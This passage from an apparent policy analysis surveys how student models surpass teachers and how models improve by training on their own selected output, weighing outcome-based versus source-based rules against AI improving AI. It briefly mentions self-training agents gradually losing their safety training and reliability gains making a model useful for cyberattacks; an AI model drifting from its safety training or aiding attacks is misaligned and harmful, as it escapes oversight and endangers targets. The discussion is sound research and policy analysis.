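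A general score requires results on at least four benchmarks, which many students may not have. Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that it prioritises frontier models and covers smaller ones less thoroughly. For a typical small student, evaluators would probably have to run most of the tests themselves.

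## How students come to surpass their teachers

A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would only match it, yet some students score higher than their teachers. The extra ability can come from the teacher, the student's own pretraining or further data, and the teacher often contributes little of it. A rule based on outcomes would ignore these differences and treat all such students alike.

### Averaging out errors

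Suppose a test has two kinds of question. On 70% of the questions, the teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time, so the right answer is its most common one. On the other 30%, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. The teacher's expected score is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

A student that always gives the teacher's most common answer scores 70%, because it gets every question of the first kind right and every question of the second kind wrong.

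Imitation alone doesn't produce this gain. A student that learns the teacher's probabilities exactly and draws its answers from them also scores 51%. The developer has to lower the student's temperature when it answers, which shifts probability towards its most common answers. If each question has only one wrong answer, the scores are:

| Temperature | First kind of question | Second kind | Whole test |
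|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 3% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0% | 69% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Averaging the teacher's answers removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it entrenches the teacher's habitual errors. As a result, the student gets wrong the questions that the teacher got right only occasionally.

The teacher in this example would also score 70% at a temperature close to zero, since its most common answers are the same as the student's. An evaluator who tested the teacher at temperature 1 and the student near zero would credit the training with a gain that came from the lower temperature.

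A human teacher has no temperature setting, so a student model trained on many people can gain something that none of them could get alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained language models, each with 50 million weights, on human games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves and results, not the rules, board positions or player ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

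At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player they had learned from. The 1500 model did not surpass the best players it had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that exact copying can't produce such a result when all the experts contribute equally. If expert i would earn an average score of Rᵢ, a student that reproduces the mixture of k experts earns

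(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ max Rᵢ

because an average is never higher than its largest member. A low temperature turns the mixture into something like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways but often agree on the sensible move, so the blunders lose the vote. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

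The vote only helps if the experts make different mistakes. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves became less varied as the rating limit rose, which may be why the 1500 model failed. That explanation rests on one failed model and a measure that leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. The researchers also cautioned that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

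### Combining several teachers

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used invented facts so that pretraining couldn't help. The researchers simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts, the student answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1.

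These experts made independent errors, which is the ideal case for voting. Language models trained on similar web pages, or on each other's output, probably share many mistakes, so voting should improve their accuracy less.

Abreu and colleagues describe a second route that works even without a vote. If experts mostly write about what they know, a student that copies the mixture will mostly copy the right expert. For two experts a and b, the student's expected score on a question is

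½(rₐ + r_b) + ½(gₐ − g_b)(rₐ − r_b)

where rₐ and r_b are the experts' expected scores and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the training text on that question. The student can beat both experts only if the second term is positive on average, meaning that the better expert tends to write more.

In the earlier example, the two teachers each score 80 on a different skill and 50 on the other. If 80% of the text on each skill comes from the better teacher, a student that copies the mixture scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 on both. This is above each teacher's average of 65 but below the better teacher's 80 on each skill.

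In the third route, the student answers questions that no single expert can. One expert might know where a company has its headquarters, and another might know who is mayor of that city. A student that learned both facts could name the mayor of the company's home city, provided it represents the facts in a form it can chain together. This comes closer to capability growth because the student answers a new kind of question, but all the knowledge still came from the teachers, and a person who could question both would reach the same answer.

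### Retraining at the same size

A student can also surpass a single teacher of the same design. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify images, then trained a new network of the same design, from fresh random weights, to match the first network's probabilities on the same images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the student's error rate was 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than the teacher's for all four versions of a design called DenseNet. For one version, the error rate fell from 17.69% to 16.69%.

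The effect was less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Two small language models did better than their teachers. Perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) fell from 80.05 to 76.97 and from 71.87 to 68.56, but these students had to train on the real text as well as the teacher's probabilities.

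One theory is that students learn which categories are similar from the probabilities the teacher gives to the wrong ones. Furlanello and colleagues tested this by shuffling the probabilities of all categories except the teacher's top choice. Students still beat their teachers in all four cases, though usually by less than without the shuffling. Another theory is that the teacher's confidence gives more weight to the examples that deserve it. To test this, the researchers trained students on the ordinary labels and weighted each image by the teacher's confidence. This helped two students, made no difference to a third and harmed the largest. Information about similar categories therefore seems to explain part of the gain, while confidence weighting alone seems to explain little.

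Neither pretraining nor extra data can explain this improvement, since the student started from scratch and saw the same images. The growth in capability is real but small, and it soon stops. Over three generations of students, the DenseNet's error rate fell from 17.69% to 16.62% and then 16.44%, before rising to 16.72%.

Furlanello and colleagues got larger gains by averaging the predictions of successive generations. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) later found that this did worse on CIFAR-10 than averaging the predictions of networks trained independently from scratch. The gain from averaging generations is therefore not evidence that a chain of teachers helps.

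The same study shows that a student can surpass its teacher and still do worse than it would have with ordinary training. Furlanello and colleagues used a much weaker network, with an error rate of 30.05%, to teach a DenseNet. The student's error rate was 24.93%, but the same DenseNet trained on human labels had an error rate of 17.69%.

Xie and colleagues at Google added more data and larger students in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2020). They trained a teacher on human-labelled photographs and used it to label 300 million more. They then trained a student of equal or larger size on both sets, and that student became the teacher for the next round. The final model correctly classified 88.4% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, 2 percentage points above the previous best.

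Noisy Student adds noise only to the student's training. The teacher labels a clean photograph, and the student has to give the same label to a distorted copy while parts of its network are switched off at random. This is meant to force the student to rely on features that survive distortion, making it more robust than its teacher. The teacher supplied the labels, but much of the student's improvement came from the extra photographs, the noise and the larger network.

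### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that were far more capable than their teachers to begin with. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

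PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
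| 22 language classification tasks | More than 20% even for very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero for the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels |

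The confidence method adds a loss term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly reduced performance when the two models were close in size.

Most of the student's ability in these experiments came from its pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that the weak teacher only needs to bring out what the strong model already knows. In a separate test using correct answers instead of the weak teacher's, showing the largest models five examples in the prompt worked about as well, on many of the language tasks, as fine-tuning them. That is hard to explain unless the models could nearly do the tasks already.

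On the preference task, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then declined as they learned their teachers' mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and about 15 on the language tasks, but a developer would need correct answers to identify that moment.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may make the problem too easy. The large models were pretrained on a great deal of human work on similar tasks, so they already had the ability, and it only needed to be brought out. An ability beyond anything in the pretraining text might be much harder to bring out this way.

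Later theory supports the main finding, with conditions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. For classification, it concludes that the weak teacher must still generalise well and have accurate confidence, and that the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

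Under an outcome test, these students would be clear cases of AI improving AI, even though their teachers knew less than they did. Burns and colleagues ran the experiments to learn how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so a ban based on that test could also restrict research on human supervision.

### Overshooting the teacher

Several papers from 2026 report students that surpass larger teachers through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and the teacher supplies the target probabilities. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the student's lead can be temporary. Their main test was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a table. Before training, the student, a small Gemma model from Google, completed 16.5% of the tasks, and its 31-billion-weight teacher completed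 68.9%. During training the student rose to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7%.

According to Zhong and colleagues, a student can surpass its teacher if imitation fixes the student's weaknesses before it removes the student's strengths. Imitation raises the probability of good moves the student had neglected, but it also lowers the probability of any move the student favours more than its teacher does, even one that works.

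They illustrate this with a task that requires two correct decisions. If pᵢ is the student's probability of getting decision i right and qᵢ is the teacher's, training changes pᵢ at the rate

λᵢ · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

where λᵢ determines how fast the student learns that decision. Suppose the teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time, so it completes 68.9% of tasks. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, which gives it 9.9%. If it learns its weak decision much faster than it unlearns its strong one, it briefly has about 99% on one and 83% on the other and completes about 82%. Continued imitation then pulls it back to the teacher's level.

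The real students did not fit this model neatly. In the model, the student has its strength from the start, but many of the successful moves that the Gemma teacher disfavoured had been very unlikely before training, with a median probability of 0.002. The student apparently learned them during training, perhaps by applying the teacher's corrections to situations that the teacher handled badly.

The peak also overstates how well the method works, because the researchers found it by looking at the test results. By the end of ordinary training, the Gemma student averaged 56.0% over three sets of tasks, the same as its teacher. A second student, from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged 53.3%, compared with 52.2% for its teacher. Zhong and colleagues kept the students ahead by removing the teacher's influence on moves in successful attempts that the teacher disfavoured. The Gemma student then finished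 at 88.9% on ALFWorld, but this training used information from the game about which attempts had succeeded.

Other recent students have surpassed their teachers by smaller margins. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that a student with 8 billion weights averaged 76.11% on six tests after a modified form of on-policy distillation, while its teacher, with 30 billion weights, averaged 73.82%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored below the teacher. The student trained with the modified form led on four mathematics competitions, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

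Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, describe a similar case in programming. They trained a copy of the student to write questions on which the teacher's probabilities would differ from the student's in ways the student could learn from. The student then practised on those questions by on-policy distillation. Nobody supplied correct answers. Student and teacher were both Qwen models with 4 billion weights, but the teacher had better post-training.

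| Programming benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 21.6 | 35.9 | 33.7 |
| MBPP+ | 68.8 | 68.5 | 72.0 |
| APPS, introductory | 46.4 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| APPS, interview | 19.1 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| APPS, competition | 8.8 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| CodeContests | 7.3 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| Average | 28.7 | 39.6 | 41.8 |

The student ended about 2 points ahead of its teacher on LiveCodeBench and behind on everything else. With 342 problems, an unpaired comparison has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The student's large gains over its own earlier scores are much better established, and they are mostly capability transferred from the teacher.

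Sun and colleagues also tried repeating the process with a larger teacher, writing new questions for the improved student each time. On three of the benchmarks, the student's average rose from 29.0 to 40.5 in the first round, but only to 40.8 in the second and 41.0 in the third, still well below the teacher's 55.6.

As with compression, a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The same 4-billion-weight student averaged 35.7 over the six benchmarks with the larger teacher and 39.6 with the smaller one. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that a teacher's usefulness depends on whether its probabilities separate the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a higher-scoring teacher may help less if it reasons very differently from the student.

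In self-distillation for language models, the teacher can be the student itself with extra information. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called SDPO, in which one copy of the model is given the result of running a program, and a copy without that result is trained to match the first copy's probabilities. The teacher has the same weights as the student, so any lasting gain has to come from the program run or from abilities that the model already had but used unreliably.

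### How much of this is capability growth

To show that a teacher helped create an ability that neither model had, a researcher would need to rule out simpler explanations. The teacher might match the trained student if it were sampled at a lower temperature or given practice on the same tasks. The original student might also reach that level with a better prompt, or with the same practice and no teacher. Few of these studies make all the relevant comparisons.

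Results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that practice matters a great deal. Their students practised on thousands of the test tasks, while the teachers had no training on them. The researchers also trained the Qwen student by reinforcement learning, using only the record of which attempts succeeded. It averaged about 60% over the three sets of tasks, 8 points above the 27-billion-weight model that served as teacher in the other runs. The student could therefore surpass that model without learning anything from it. Training with both the teacher and the record of successes raised the average by about 5 points, to 65.7%.

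There is reasonable evidence that a teacher can help a student surpass it, at least on narrow tasks with small models. The evidence that imitation alone can produce a large and lasting advantage over the teacher is much weaker. The born-again networks gained about a point, the chess models mainly removed human errors, and the strong students of weak teachers already had most of the ability they showed. An outcome test would detect all of these cases, but it would often attribute abilities to the teacher that came from elsewhere.

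## Models trained on their own selected output

A model can be its own teacher if it trains on the best of what it produces. This method is called expert iteration, and it repeats four steps:

1. The current model generates candidates, by searching ahead or by making many attempts.
2. A selection procedure keeps the better ones.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce results like those.
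4. The new model replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

The selected output is better on average than the model's ordinary output, so there is something to gain from imitating it.

### Tree search as the teacher

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used this loop to learn Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert was a tree search, a program that explores possible continuations before choosing a move, and it ran 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict the search's choices without looking ahead.

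After training on about 400,000 of the search's moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against it. The researchers then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves. This halved the search's speed, but the guided search won 97% of games against the original. The original search with twice as many simulations would have won only 56%. In later rounds, new networks imitated the guided search and made it stronger again. Networks from late in training comfortably beat earlier searches.

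DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the same method independently for the game of Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started in 2017 from random weights and used no human games. Its network gives each move a probability pₐ and estimates the result of the game, v. A search of 1,600 simulations turns these into better move probabilities πₐ, and the finished game supplies the true result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

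(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second trains it to imitate the search, which has the same effect on the weights as matching a teacher's probabilities in distillation.

After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.

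| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which began with human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

For comparison, the World Economic Forum (2017) rated the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700, so the network alone was probably weaker than the best people and needed search to surpass them. The system's strength didn't come from human games either. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did but lost to that player within the first day of training.

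### Keeping the right answers

In language models, repeated attempts usually take the place of tree search, and an answer key takes the place of the game's result. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and a handful of worked examples. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer for each training question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and had the resulting model write the next round's reasoning.

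This loop stalls when the model can't solve any new questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues used what they call rationalisation, in which they gave the model the correct answer to a question it had failed as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint marked "grocery cart" as correct. They then removed the hint, so the model trained as if it had found the answer unaided.

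| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the final model nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was 30 times larger and scored 73.0%. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, especially when guessing among five options is right 20% of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning and led to worse models. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 solved too few for it to work, even in arithmetic.

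*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The largest model scored 41.0% on the test after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop added only 1.6 points.

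On the programming benchmark APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the test score fell in the second. Scores on the training problems kept rising, which suggests the model was overfitting to a set of only 2,342 problems.

Singh and colleagues also compared the model's own solutions with human ones, which most studies don't do. Using about 5,000 problems, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution per problem and another copy on one of the model's own correct solutions per problem. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better.

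### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, learned from its own attempts in much smaller steps. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules checked the answer and its format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with those of the other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation)

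Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an Aᵢ of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question, the same limit that stalled STaR.

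Unlike STaR and ReST-EM, R1-Zero learned from its failures as well as its successes, and each update continued from the current weights. The methods are otherwise closely related. Zelikman and colleagues showed that discarding wrong answers approximates a standard reinforcement learning objective. Singh and colleagues say the main difference is how often the model that writes the attempts is replaced. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes DeepSeek's method as a single loop that generates the data and trains on it.

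R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training updates. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. DeepSeek had not first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. It then combined both approaches to make R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version wrote candidate answers, and DeepSeek used the best of them, along with other material, for fine-tuning.

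### Models that set their own problems

These language models still needed people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes that requirement in programming. A model proposes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program and records the output, rejecting any program that is invalid, unsafe or inconsistent in its results. The same model then practises predicting the output, working out the input from the output, or writing the program from examples of what it does. Running the program supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

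R-Zero (2025) starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger learns to write problems near the limit of the solver's ability, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). R-Zero relies on signals from the models themselves, such as whether repeated answers to the same problem agree.

R-Zero's early gains did not last. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) reports that after ten rounds the model scored 11.57 points lower than its starting model. Some of its questions were invalid, and many repeated the same mathematical task in different words. By the fifth round, a few types of task made up much of the training data. The paper's system, R-Quest, rejects invalid questions and detects repeated tasks. It finished 5.75 points above its starting model and scored highest in the tenth round, so the experiment doesn't show when it would stop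 improving.

*R-Diverse* (2026) explains why repetition is hard to prevent. Earlier systems checked for variety only within the current batch, so old questions could return in later rounds. They also compared only wording, so they did not detect repetition when two differently worded questions required the same reasoning.

Several successors add features to stabilise the loop. *Dr. Zero* (2026) lets both models use a search system, and rewards the question writer less for easy questions as the solver improves. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge alongside the challenger and solver. SPICE bases its questions on existing documents, although *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it therefore depends on human writing.

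People who favour a ban have most reason to fear the loop in which models write both the questions and the answers, but it is so far the least stable. A study discussed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found that collapse is the normal result when developers fail to control what enters the training data or to tie rewards to reality. Failure can still be harmful. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work in which isolated groups of self-training agents gradually lost their safety training, which a test of capability alone wouldn't reveal.

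### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero may have learned to solve new kinds of problem, or it may have learned to solve on the first try what its base model (the pretrained model it started from) already solved occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

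1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can improve on one attempt and get worse on many. Take a test with two problems:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3% | 30% |
| Average pass@128 | 86% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing reasoning more likely but added no new reasoning,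 whereas distillation from a stronger teacher did.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The sample is small, but these results make it unlikely that luck explains the whole pattern.

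Short training may be a better explanation. One programming model in the study trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 problems. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and improved sharply around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers. Steps in different runs aren't directly comparable, but a short run may end before new abilities appear. Yue and colleagues suggest that continued scaling might produce them.

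*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that other studies have found substantial increases in pass@k after training. Singh and colleagues found that their trained PaLM 2 model beat its base model at every k they tested. But its lead was usually largest at a single attempt, so the base model might have overtaken it with more attempts than they tested.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can build new abilities by making the steps of a longer task more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) is 0.5%. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time on a single attempt. The full solution is new for practical purposes, even though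 the model could already do each step some of the time.

On this account, the choice of problems matters as much as the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that under standard training, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, which are where it most needs new reasoning. The paper reports that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can let a model solve previously unsolved problems at large k.

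AlphaGo Zero also shows that a model can go far beyond its starting ability by training on its own output. Its first network played at random, and no realistic number of attempts would have produced champion-level play. But every game has a winner, so it could learn from its games even at the start, whereas a language model that fails a problem 16 times out of 16 has no successful attempt to learn from.

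The evidence suggests that standard training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, while training on well-chosen problems can extend them. The second claim is newer and rests on fewer studies. Some studies reviewed in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* found that models' first-try scores rose while their answers became less varied and their performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

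Improving reliability alone can still matter a great deal for safety. An attacker who can test cyberattacks in private can make 128 attempts and keep the one that works, so the base model may already be dangerous. If a failed attempt would alert the target, the first attempt has to work, and training could make a nearly useless model dangerous by making it more reliable.

### What an outcome test would catch

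In expert iteration, the teacher and student are the same model one round apart, so every successful round produces a student that is better than its teacher. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher and used a kind of outcome test for quality control. Each new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, a threshold two standard errors above an even score, before it could generate training games. The three-day run produced about 700 candidates.

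Each round of current language-model training improves the model too little to test this way. DeepSeek used each batch of R1-Zero's attempts for 16 updates, so the run had about 650 rounds, and the AIME score rose by an average of 0.1 points per round. Detecting a gap that small would take about four million questions in an unpaired comparison with scores near 50%. A developer could therefore claim that no version was measurably better than the one before. Regulators would have to compare the model at the start of the run with the model at the end, and by that comparison R1-Zero would clearly fall under the ban.

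Most current reasoning models would also count as cases of AI improving AI. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards the dominant way to train such models after pretraining. Weak models would count too, including the version of GPT-J trained with STaR.

If Yue and colleagues are right, a rule that covers this training but exempts distillation from a stronger teacher is nearly backwards for anyone worried about a particular model gaining new abilities.

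A drafter could narrow the test by counting the search or selection as part of the teacher. R1-Zero's teacher would then be the previous version with 16 attempts and an answer key, and the new version would rarely beat that teacher in a single attempt. AlphaGo Zero's network without search would fall more than 2,000 Elo points short of its teacher, the same network with search. But the narrower test would exempt almost all expert iteration, including the run that took AlphaGo Zero from random moves to beating the strongest existing Go program in 40 days.

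## Whether the gain comes from an outside check or from a model's judgement

An outcome test covers nearly all expert iteration or almost none of it, depending on what counts as the teacher. A source test depends instead on where the gain came from. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determined who had won, whereas R-Zero relied on agreement among a model's repeated answers. A source test would be more lenient for AlphaGo Zero because its new information came from outside the model.

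### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right, and a developer trains only on those that pass a check. If the check accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 79%

| Check | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
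|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate check | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Weak judge | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Judge that can't tell them apart | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that a solution is right by the ratio of the acceptance rate for right solutions to the rate for wrong ones. The model starts with 3 right solutions for every 7 wrong ones. The accurate check multiplies those odds by 9, and the weak judge by 1.5. Requiring six independent approvals from the weak judge would multiply them by about 11, but fewer than 5% of the right solutions would pass. In practice, a model that grades the same solution six times tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

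This formula doesn't depend on where the check comes from. A program that runs poorly written tests can let through more wrong solutions than a good model judge, so the source test doesn't measure how much a check helps.

It also matters how much of the information the check supplies. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, five numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Its default answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%.

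The network could often produce a right answer but couldn't identify it. Picking one of 50 candidates takes less than 6 bits, while writing out five numbers to three significant digits takes about 50 bits. An outside check would therefore supply the information the network lacked, but the network would still supply most of each answer.

### What happens without a check

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model trains on the unselected output of the one before. They called the resulting decline model collapse. Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words, a sample of 10,000 words has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained on a sample without the word can't learn it or pass it on. Over many generations, the output loses most of its variety. *Rate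 of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies how quickly this happens.

In the main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, and trained the next model on that. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text. Even without any original text, the later models were far better at the task than the model before fine-tuning, which had a perplexity of 115.

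In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that developers usually add synthetic data to their existing data instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small GPT-2 models, each with 9 million weights, on simple children's stories.

| Training data for each new model | Loss of model 1 | Model 4 | Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's stories | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
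| Only synthetic stories, but more each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not tested |
| The original stories and all synthetic ones so far | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not reported |

For a simple linear model, they proved that accumulating data keeps the error within a fixed limit. If the first model's error is E₁, the error of model n is

E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65 · E₁

When new data replaces old, the error grows in proportion to n instead.

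Gerstgrasser and colleagues call the original stories real data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, so human authorship can't have prevented collapse in this experiment. The loop avoided collapse because it kept a fixed body of text that its own models hadn't written. Ordinary pretraining is closer to this case than to a loop that replaces its data each round, since developers such as the K2 team mix synthetic text with trillions of tokens from the web.

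Other researchers are less reassured. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that larger models are more prone to collapse. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a model's error can stay bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, even if more data no longer reduces it. *Context Collapse* also accepts that careful accumulation can prevent catastrophic outcomes.

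### How good the check has to be

Most of these pessimistic results assume that nobody selects the data. Feng and colleagues worked out how much selection helps in a simple case, where a student has to choose between two labels and has unlimited synthetic data. Let φ be the chance that the check accepts a right label and ψ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The student becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels in the original data is below

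p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if the share is above it. The threshold is 0.9 for the accurate check in the earlier example, 0.6 for the weak judge and 0.5 for the useless one. With 70% of the labels wrong, only the accurate check is good enough. The threshold is the point at which half the accepted labels are right, so the student simply learns whichever label is in the majority.

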